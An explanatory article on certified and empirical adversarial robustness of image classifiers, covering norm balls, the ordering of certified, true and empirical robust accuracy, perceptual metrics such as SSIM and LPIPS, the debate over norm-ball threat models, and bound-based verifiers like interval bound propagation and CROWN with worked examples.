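# Certified and empirical robustness: proofs over a fixed norm ball and attacks with flexible perturbations

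## What certified and empirical robustness claim

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep its correct answer when someone alters the input to cause an error. Researchers assess it in two ways. Certified robustness requires a proof that no change to a given input within a fixed mathematical distance alters the prediction. Empirical robustness is measured by searching for changes that do alter the prediction and counting the inputs for which the search finds none. Much of this work concerns image classifiers.

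An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score, and the margin is that score minus the second-highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model misclassify it, without changing its true label.

Spammers had been evading linear filters for years, and *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes that weakness as a known problem before 2010. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), used gradient descent to evade nonlinear classifiers as well, including neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that hardly visible changes could fool deep image classifiers, and coined the term "adversarial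 example". On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes tailored to the model, at about a sixteenth of that size, reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy under random noise is therefore a very poor guide to worst-case accuracy.

### Measuring the size of a change

Three norms are commonly used to measure how far an altered image is from the original. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

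| Change to the four pixels | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2, +0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the attacker may submit. A norm ball is a perturbation set containing every input within a fixed distance, the radius ε, of the original. Researchers adopted norm balls as a stand-in for changes too small to notice. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, illustrates their shapes on a two-pixel image, where the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball a circle and the ℓ∞ ball a square. The two 2013 papers already used different norms. Biggio and colleagues limited the ℓ1 norm of the change in their digit experiment, allowing a total of 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels, while Szegedy and colleagues looked for the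 smallest ℓ2 change that would cause a misclassification.

The choice of norm changes the robustness radius even for a very simple model. Suppose a classifier scores class A as the sum of the first and third pixels and class B as the sum of the second and fourth. The example image gets 1.5 for A and 0.9 for B, a margin of 0.6. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change all four pixels by ε at once, so the margin falls by up to 4ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.15. Under an ℓ2 limit, the margin falls by at most 2ε, so the attacker needs ε = 0.3. Under an ℓ1 limit, it falls by at most ε, so the attacker needs ε = 0.6. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if its norm is also given.

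### What gets proved and what gets counted

A classifier is robust at an input if its prediction is the same for every member of the perturbation set around that input. For a norm ball, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, write this as

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x), for all x′,

where x is the original input, x′ an altered one and F(x) the predicted class. A certificate is a proof of this statement for one input. A program that produces such proofs is a sound verifier if it never declares a prediction robust when it is not.

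The definition does not mention the true label, so if the model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*. They also point out that being robust and being provably robust are independent properties. Heavy training can make a model hard to fool while leaving no practical way to prove that it is robust. A linear classifier, such as the four-pixel one, always has an exact certificate, but its certified radii are tiny if its margins are small.

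To get from single inputs to a score for the model, researchers count over a test set:

- Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a proof at the stated radius.
- True robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and on which it really is robust, whether or not anyone can show it.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and that survive every attack the evaluators ran.

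Papers use these terms inconsistently. Mangal and colleagues call certified accuracy "verified robust accuracy". *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share that a verifier proves, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. It is safer to check whether a verifier or an attack produced the number than to trust the label.

### Why the three accuracies come in order

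Li and colleagues frame verification as a minimisation problem, and the ordering follows from this. For a correctly classified input, let m be the minimum, over the perturbation set, of the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The model is robust at that input if m is positive.

A verifier computes a number L that is guaranteed not to exceed m, typically by replacing the network with a simpler bound on its behaviour. If L is above zero, so is m, and the input is certified. An attack tries particular altered inputs, for instance by following the gradient of the model's error, and the lowest value it finds, U, cannot be less than m. If U is below zero, the attack has found an adversarial example. If U is above zero but L is not, the verifier has not certified the input and the attack has not found an adversarial example.

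So every input with a proof is robust, and every robust input survives every attack. Divide all three counts by the size of the same test set and the result is

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The middle quantity is the one people want, but it usually can't be computed in practice. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) calls the exact check computationally intractable for an ℓ∞ ball and uses the upper bound instead, which stronger attacks lower. A complete verifier is sound and always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, so it would find the exact value given enough time. But the problem is NP-complete, and such verifiers scale poorly to networks of ordinary size.

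Real numbers give a feel for the gap. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built a family of networks named BRONet. The design limits how fast the scores can change as the pixels change, so a large margin translates directly into an ℓ2 certificate. They tested a medium-sized version on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four attacks. Subtracting their published figures from one another sorts the test images into four groups, in per cent:

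| ℓ2 radius | Wrong before any change | Broken by AutoAttack | Neither proved nor broken | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 18.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 69.9 |
| 72/255 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 55.3 |
| 108/255 | 18.9 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 40.4 |

At the largest radius, true robust accuracy lies between 40.4% and 62.6%. The undecided 22.2% can contain both robust images for which the bound was too loose and fragile images on which the attack failed, and the two accuracies alone can't show how many there are of each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness, and that a loose certificate can fail on a robust model. Deciding any of the remaining images requires a tighter bound or a stronger attack.

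The gap can also be very small. The comparison figures that Lai and colleagues collected include a network trained with interval bound propagation, a method that shapes the network so that simple bounds on it are tight. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the network has 35.3% certified accuracy and 35.4% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a tenth of a point. A narrow gap means that the measurement is precise, not that accuracy is high, and this network is only 48.9% accurate even on unaltered images.

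The ordering also serves as an error check. If an attack breaks an image that the verifier certified for the same perturbation set, there is a mistake in the proof or the code. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports standard, certified and AutoAttack accuracy side by side, so a reader can subtract one from another and spot an impossible order. Lai and colleagues similarly use their AutoAttack results to support their certificates. That support is fairly weak, because a faulty verifier could wrongly certify many images that the attack also misses.

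Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. Its certificates hold with a stated confidence, often 99.9%, so the lower bound has a small chance of being wrong.

Certified accuracy also supports a claim about accuracy on new data under attack, under two conditions given by Mangal and colleagues. Inputs with different true labels must lie at least 2ε apart, and the true label must stay the same throughout each ball. Then no attack that stays inside the ball, including one not yet invented, can push expected accuracy below expected certified accuracy. A finite test set only estimates expected certified accuracy, so the estimate has sampling error.

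### Two differences inside one contrast

People often use "certified versus empirical" to compare both the method (proof or search for attacks) and the allowed perturbations (a single norm ball or a set with a different shape). All four combinations exist, but the two differences are easy to confuse because most certificates cover norm balls, while attackers outside the laboratory have no reason to stay within one.

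| | Inside one norm ball | Not confined to one norm ball |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A proof that no change within an ℓ2 ball alters the prediction | A proof that no rotation within a range of angles alters the prediction |
| Search | A gradient attack that stays inside an ℓ∞ ball | A flexible attack that may vary the type and size of the change, under a perceptual limit |

Rotations are in the top row because they have a short mathematical description. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels, some of them by a lot, and Mangal and colleagues note that no ℓp ball represents the set of rotated copies. But researchers can bound the parameters of the rotation instead of the pixels, which again gives them a definite set over which to prove robustness.

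The bottom right cell is harder to turn into a proof because a flexible attack is usually limited by a perceptual distance, which can guide a search but is an unreliable basis for a proof. Such a distance, for example LPIPS, compares two images through the internal activations of a trained network and is meant to track how different they look to people. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that attacks based on perceptual scores exist. Mangal and colleagues argue that a proof resting on a learned similarity model would be unsound, because an attacker could fool the classifier and the similarity model together. *Perceptual metrics*, an article from the German AI organisation appliedAI, objects to using such scores even for comparing attacks, because adversarial samples can fool the scores as well.

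Certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy when both are measured over the same perturbation set, but it can when the sets differ. BRONet-L, the larger network from Lai and colleagues, has 42.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, but its empirical robust accuracy is 21.0% under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255. So at least 21.5% of the test images have a valid ℓ2 certificate but are misclassified under the ℓ∞ attack.

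There is nothing wrong with either figure. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing every one of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, four times the certified radius of 0.42. The attack simply found its examples outside the region that the proof covers. The four-pixel classifier behaves the same way: it has a certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, and shifting each pixel by 0.2 in the worst direction still flips its prediction, because that shift has an ℓ2 length of 0.4. (The order does survive if the certified set contains the whole attacked set. The same BRONet-L certificate covers every ℓ∞ change up to about 1.9/255.)

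Recent papers still compare certified and empirical accuracy under different norms. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified ℓ2 accuracy against accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack. It attributes the wide gap at large perturbation sizes to "norm mismatch" and the gap at small sizes to pessimistic certificates. But the norms differ at small sizes too, so the plot cannot show whether a gap comes from a loose proof, a weak attack or the change of norm.

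*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes a similar comparison and calls the result a consistency check, not a proof. It also notes a second problem, which is that its empirical figure counts only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, while its certified figure counts all inputs. If a model is right on 80% of inputs and an attack breaks a tenth of those, the first way of counting gives 90% and the second gives 72%. The paper takes a gap of up to 30 points as a sign that its statistical bound, computed from 200 noisy samples, is conservative. The bound may be conservative, but the different denominators also widen the gap, and the attack may widen it too, since it was designed on a substitute model and then tried on the real one.

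A flexible attack is designed to search beyond a fixed norm ball, so it can find failures that a certificate doesn't cover. Suppose a model is certified for an ℓ2 ball around a photograph, and an attacker finds a tinted, slightly warped copy that people still label correctly but the model does not. If the copy lies outside the ball, the attack succeeds and the certificate remains valid. The attack disproves the broader claim that the model tolerates changes people ignore, but the certificate covers only changes inside the ball, so only a failure there would contradict it.

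## Choosing which changes to allow

A failure outside a certified ball matters only if the altered image belongs in the perturbation set. Researchers have to choose that set before running a verifier or an attack, and most choose a norm ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may add any change whose norm is at most ε.

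Norm balls became standard partly because people almost never notice the changes in a small enough ball, such as one that limits each pixel's change to 1/255. A model that changes its answer within such a ball has made an obvious mistake. Norm balls are also convenient because a single number, the radius ε, describes the whole set. An attack can stay inside an ℓ∞ ball by clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value after each step, and a verifier can start from the same per-pixel intervals. Evaluators also assume that every image in the ball keeps the true label of the original, so nobody has to label the altered images by hand.

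Gilmer and colleagues trace this way of scoring to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow among them, reported in 2018 that the best solutions by then did not seem to carry over.

### Converting one norm into another

For a change δ to an image with d values, the norms limit each other:

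‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂.

The left-hand sides are equal when only one value changes, and the right-hand sides when every value changes by the same amount.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. An ℓ2 certificate therefore needs a radius of at least 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74 to cover the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. ImageNet photographs are larger, and models usually receive them as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. That makes √d about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/388, or 0.66/255.

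| | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ2 radius that covers an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Smallest ℓ1 radius that covers an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 | 96.4 | 4,722 |
| Largest ℓ∞ radius that fits inside an ℓ2 radius of 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |

Ordinary image files store each value in steps of 1/255, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.66/255 contains no stored image except the original. The ℓ2 certificate, however, covers an attacker who moves 65,025 of the 150,528 values by one step each, or who moves a single value from 0 to 1.

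The meaning of an ℓ2 radius also depends on image resolution. Doubling the width and height of two images by repeating their pixels doubles the ℓ2 distance between them but leaves the ℓ∞ distance unchanged. For changes spread over the whole image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is therefore a weaker claim on a large image than on a small one, because it covers only smaller changes to each pixel.

Even within one norm, a radius limits the size of a change but not how it is distributed. Under an ℓ1 limit of 4, an attacker can change four values from 0 to 1 or shift 1,020 values by 1/255 each. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) reran three ℓ1 attacks on undefended models, keeping the ℓ1 limit fixed and adding a cap on the change to any single value. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least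 95% of the attack's original success. At those caps, the median peak change fell by 80%, and the effective number of altered values nearly tripled. Two attacks with the same ℓ1 radius can therefore produce images that look quite different.

### Where distance and perception disagree

If an image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, most people would struggle to see the difference. But every value has changed from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The ℓ∞ distance is 1 and, at CIFAR-10 size, the ℓ2 distance is 55.4, both the largest possible. Photographs are less extreme, although Gilmer and colleagues note that a one-pixel shift is large in every ℓp norm for most images. Blurring, by contrast, changes an image's appearance a lot but its ℓ2 position only slightly. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang,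 Isola and colleagues (2018) attribute this to pixel-by-pixel measures treating each pixel as independent of its neighbours.

A ball can also be so large that the true label changes inside it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) edited two ImageNet photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry. The edits had ℓ2 sizes of 19 and 22. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible, so a ball around either original that is large enough to include this noise also includes the edited photograph.

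An altered image is an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label has changed but the model's prediction has not. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

The main experiment used MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which models had become robust to sizeable norm balls. For a given digit, a program slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, found the one closest to the original, and changed the original to look more like it, within the allowed limit. The program made 100 images for each norm tested, and one author made 50 more by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of its labellers gave it the same new label.

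| ℓ∞ radius on MNIST | True label changed, made by program | True label changed, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

With a limit on the number of altered pixels instead (the ℓ0 norm), the program succeeded on 55% of digits, altering an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels in the successful images. The labellers were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so ambiguous handwriting can't explain these results. But a radius of 0.4 is very permissive, since it lets an attacker add new strokes at 40% of full brightness and dim old ones to 60%.

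Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published model with 87% certified accuracy at this radius. On the 100 images their program had made, the model still gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched those of the human labellers on only 63%. On the handmade images, they matched on 12%. The proofs were correct, but certified accuracy supports a claim about accuracy under attack only if the true label stays the same throughout each ball, which was not the case here.

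Defended models agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Among the program's images at radius 0.4 whose label had really changed, the undefended network agreed with people on 51%, while a model with 60% empirical robust accuracy at that radius agreed on 8%. These percentages come from a few dozen images, but the pattern held for every defended model in the comparison.

No choice of radius solves this. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. A radius above ε*(x) includes images the model should classify differently, while a radius below it leaves out harmless changes that are large in the chosen norm, such as the shifted stripes. Avoiding both errors requires a distance that places every image with the same label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such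 a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour without error.

For colour photographs, the usual radius of 8/255 is smaller than the changes that earlier studies had shown could alter an image's label. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet cat that took on the look of a shower curtain at 16/255. But even 8/255 may be too large for some images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks at that radius on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, which "not infrequently" changed the class that people saw. This evidence is informal, because it comes from a lecture audience that agreed with the attacker's target when choosing from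 a limited set of classes. It doesn't show how often people would do so unprompted.

People can also notice a change that is too small to alter the label. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed altered images to people and measured how often they noticed the alteration. The subjects almost always missed the weakest attacks and detected stronger ones at a "semi-consistent" rate. An evaluator who wants changes to go unnoticed therefore needs a smaller radius than one who only wants them to preserve the label.

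### SSIM and LPIPS

Since norms track perception poorly, researchers often report a perceptual score next to the radius. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time. For a pair of matching windows x and y, it uses the mean brightness of each (μx and μy), the variance of each (σx² and σy²), and their covariance σxy, which is high if the two windows are bright and dark in the same places:

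SSIM(x, y) = (2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂) / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)].

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable when the windows are nearly black or nearly uniform. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

Uniformly brightening a window with mean 0.5 by 0.1 does not change the variance or covariance, so only the brightness terms change, and SSIM is 0.98. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 25.5/255, three times the usual radius. SSIM does worst on the shifted stripes. Both windows have the same mean and the same variance of 0.25, but their covariance is −0.25, so SSIM is about −1, the lowest possible score. SSIM is no better than a pixel norm here, and Zhang and colleagues point out that its designers did not build it for images whose contents have moved.

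LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, comes from Zhang and colleagues. Despite the name it is a distance, so identical images score 0. The calculation has four steps:

1. Feed both images through a trained image classifier and record the activations at several layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect generated images, takes five layers of a network called VGG16.
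2. Normalise the activations at each position, so that overall strength doesn't dominate, and subtract one image's activations from the other's.
3. Multiply each channel of the difference by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

*Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) writes this as

D(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ωₗ ⊙ (F̂ˡₕ𝓌 − F̂ˡ₀,ₕ𝓌)‖₂²,

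where F̂ˡ and F̂ˡ₀ are the two sets of activations at layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width, h and 𝓌 pick out a position, and ωₗ holds the channel weights (⊙ means multiplying value by value).

The weights in LPIPS come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64 × 64 patch with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original, collecting about 484,000 answers. To check for subjectivity, they also flashed pairs of patches for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Internal activations matched people's answers much better than SSIM did. The distortions included noise, blur, warping, compression and the outputs of image-processing networks, but no adversarial attacks. Using LPIPS to judge an attack therefore extrapolates beyond the distortions that people judged.

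In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that answer questions about images, limiting every change to 8/255. For scale, they compared the altered images with the results of two harmless operations, near-lossless JPEG compression and a two-pixel crop followed by resizing.

| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
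|---|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG copy | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack is about as large a change as the crop when measured by LPIPS, but the crop is a much larger change when measured by SSIM, for the same reason that the shifted stripes score so badly. An evaluator who required an SSIM of at least 0.8 would allow the typical attack and reject a harmless crop.

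LPIPS also varied widely between images. The attack used almost its full 8/255 on nearly every image, yet LPIPS reached 0.385 on one of them, nearly six times the mean, so perturbations with the same radius can differ in visibility. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that close inspection reveals the change in a minority of images, and they make "no claim of invisibility". Shirian and colleagues likewise treat lower LPIPS scores in their own results only as evidence of lower measured distortion.

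### The dispute over norm balls

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. People who pirate a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers tolerate the result. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker may not need to change anything, because any classifier with test error gets some unaltered images wrong. Many defences increase that error, which makes such images easier to find.

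Gilmer and colleagues also ignored the radius when they attacked the best MNIST defence of the time, which had withstood many attempts to break it inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from the digit's strokes, but by any amount. The digits stayed readable, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also made the model misclassify it, after a median of six tries and without access to the model's weights.

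Mangal and colleagues took up the objection five years later. They report that critics in the literature call the norm-ball attacker both too weak, because real attackers don't respect a radius, and too strong, because few real attackers can set every pixel at will. They reply that ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. They add that nobody can define similarity in meaning between two images in a form that a verifier could use.

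The minimal-requirement argument is sound as long as the norm ball lies inside the set of inputs the attacker can submit. If an attacker can upload any file, they can submit every stored image within 1/255 of a photograph, and a model that fails on one of those images fails against that attacker. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness than failing it is of vulnerability, as the background-pixel attack shows. For an attacker who can only put a sticker on a sign, even a failure may be irrelevant, because they can't change every pixel by 1/255. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, robustness throughout the ball isn't even desirable.

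The argument about specification explains why researchers prove robustness over norm balls and other sets with a short mathematical description. The hardness result from Tramèr and colleagues supports this argument, at least for distances that must match human labels perfectly, though a proof can still cover a learned distance designed with known bounds. But the argument gives no reason to think that attackers stay within a norm ball. It also doesn't restrict the search for adversarial images, because an attack can use an imperfect perceptual distance as a guide and people can check the images it finds.

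Gilmer and colleagues show that a norm-ball score does not by itself measure security. Their case against studying norm balls at all is weaker, and Goodfellow notes in the paper that he still considers small-norm work useful as basic research. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that ℓp robustness can help against other kinds of change, but Gilmer and colleagues cite the MNIST defence, which failed against small changes in other norms. How well ℓp robustness carries over seems to vary from model to model, so an evaluator who wants to rely on it has to test for it.

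### Starting from what the attacker controls

The scenarios that Gilmer and colleagues describe suggest a practical way to choose the perturbation set, which is to write down what the attacker can alter and what the alteration must preserve, then derive the set from both.

| Attacker | Can alter | What has to survive | Changes to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate streaming a boxing match | Every frame | Viewers can follow the match | Crops, borders, re-filmed footage |
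| Banned visitor passing a camera and guards | Their own face | It looks like a real, mostly uncovered face | Disguises, worn by any member of the group |
| Malware author | The whole program | The program still does its job | Any rewriting that keeps its function |
| Thief with a stolen phone | Whatever the camera sees | Nothing | Any input the thief can physically produce |

None of these sets is a norm ball, although the pirate's set includes a small norm ball around each frame. The starting image matters as much as the change made to it. A norm-ball test gives the attacker a random test image, but someone trying to get prohibited photographs past a filter can pick whichever photograph works best. Average accuracy over random starting images therefore overestimates how well the filter holds up against that attacker.

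When an attacker controls only part of the input, for example by placing a sticker on a sign, the natural choice is to allow any pixel values inside a region of limited size and no change outside it. A small ℓ∞ ball would be wrong here because it forbids a bright sticker and permits faint changes to the sky behind the sign.

A norm ball is a reasonable choice when the attacker can edit the whole file and has some reason to keep the change small, or when the aim is only to test the minimal requirement. The evaluator then needs to check the radius against human labels. Following the MNIST design, they can alter images towards the nearest example of another class, mix them with unaltered ones, and lower the radius until labellers stop changing their answers. Some of the alterations should be handmade, because at radius 0.4 the program changed only 37% of labels, while a person with an image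 editor changed 88%. Reporting several radii, as Redgrave and Czajka do with 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, also lets readers pick the one that fits their own attacker.

A proof needs exact limits on the allowed changes, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees or a patch of at most 40 × 40 pixels. A search for attacks can also use a looser rule, such as "the person must still be recognisable", as long as someone looks at the images it finds.

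## Proving a prediction with bounds on the network

A verifier has to show that the margin stays positive for every image in the chosen perturbation set. It uses the network's weights to compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole set at once, because there are too many images to test one at a time. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or move up or down by 1/255, there are about 3^3,072 versions, a number with nearly 1,500 digits.

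Most of these methods were designed for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum; otherwise, it is inactive and outputs 0. As long as no unit switches between these states, the margin is a linear function of the input, which is easy to minimise over a norm ball. Unstable units, which are active for some inputs in the ball and inactive for others, make the minimisation difficult.

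A network with two inputs and two units is small enough to check by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), margin = h₁ − h₂.

At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1, so the margin is 2. The verifier must determine how far the margin can fall when each coordinate of the input may change by up to ε.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6, x₁ lies between 1.4 and 2.6, and x₂ between 0.4 and 1.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies between 1.8 and 4.2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −0.2 and 2.2. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so h₁ lies between 1.8 and 4.2 and h₂ between 0 and 2.2. These ranges allow a negative margin, as low as 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, so they don't prove the prediction.

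The bound is loose because it combines values that can't occur together. h₁ is 1.8 only when x₁ is 1.4, but h₂ is 2.2 only when x₁ is 2.6. In a deep network, impossible combinations like this accumulate from layer to layer. Li and colleagues rank interval bound propagation as the loosest of the linear relaxations in their survey. But it is fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

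### Linear relaxation

A tighter method remembers how each unit depends on the inputs. CROWN, which dates from 2018, does this in four steps:

1. Find a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each unit's weighted sum z.
2. Leave stable units as they are, and enclose each unstable unit between two straight lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which passes through 0 at z = l and through u at z = u. The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1.
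3. Work backwards from the margin to the inputs. Replace each unstable unit with its lower line if it raises the margin and with its upper line if it lowers the margin. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true margin.
4. Minimise this function over the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, the minimum is its value at the original input, minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For an ℓ2 ball, the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients replaces that sum.

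In the example at radius 0.6, h₁ is always active, so it equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The unit h₂ is unstable, with l = −0.2 and u = 2.2, and it lowers the margin. Its upper line has a slope of 2.2/2.4, or about 0.917, which gives

margin ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.917(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) = 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.183.

At (2, 1) this function is 1.9, and its coefficients add up to 2. Its minimum over the ball is therefore 1.9 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.70, which is above zero, so the prediction is certified. The true minimum is 0.8, so the linear bound is only 0.1 below it.

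The example never uses the lower line, but larger networks do. Any slope from 0 to 1 for this line gives a valid bound, and a later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that raise the bound the most. A poor choice of slope can leave a robust prediction unproved, but it can't produce a false proof.

### Branch and bound

At a radius of 0.95, the difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.9 to 2.9. The upper line for h₂ now lies further above the true output, and the linear bound falls to −0.35. A verifier can recover the lost precision by treating the two states of h₂ separately:

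- If h₂ is active, it equals x₁ − x₂, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0.05, the margin is at least 0.1.
- If h₂ is inactive, it equals 0, so the margin is x₁ + x₂. Since x₁ is at least 1.05 and x₂ at least 0.05, the margin is at least 1.1.

Every input in the ball belongs to one of the two cases, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere and the prediction is certified.

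The bound in the inactive case could be tighter, because it ignores the condition that makes h₂ inactive, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. A method called β-CROWN uses such conditions by adding a term to the margin, here β(x₁ − x₂), where β is any non-negative number. This term is never positive in the inactive case, so a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1 the expression becomes 2x₁, which is at least 2.1, the exact minimum for that case. The extra precision makes no difference here, but in a large network it can save the verifier from splitting further.

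The verifier computes a bound for each case, discards the cases with a positive bound, and splits the others on another unstable unit. It repeats these steps until no cases are left or it finds an input with a negative margin. Once every unit in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the verifier can compute the minimum exactly, so the search always ends. Some verifiers split the input ranges instead, which works well when a network has few inputs.

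### A failed proof is not an attack

The two-unit network has an adversarial example only if the radius exceeds 1, because the margin can reach zero only when x₂ reaches zero. Interval bounds can prove the prediction only up to a radius of 0.5, and linear relaxation only up to about 0.83.

| ℓ∞ radius | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
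| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.70 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.95 | −1.8 | −0.35 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 1.05 | −2.2 | −0.65 | −0.1 | No |

The linear bound is negative at radius 0.95 and radius 1.05, but an adversarial example exists only at 1.05. At radius 0.95, the linear bound is lowest at the input (1.05, 0.05). The real network gives h₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 1.0 on that input, so the margin is 0.1. The relaxation allows h₂ to be as high as 1.45 there, a value the network does not produce on that input.

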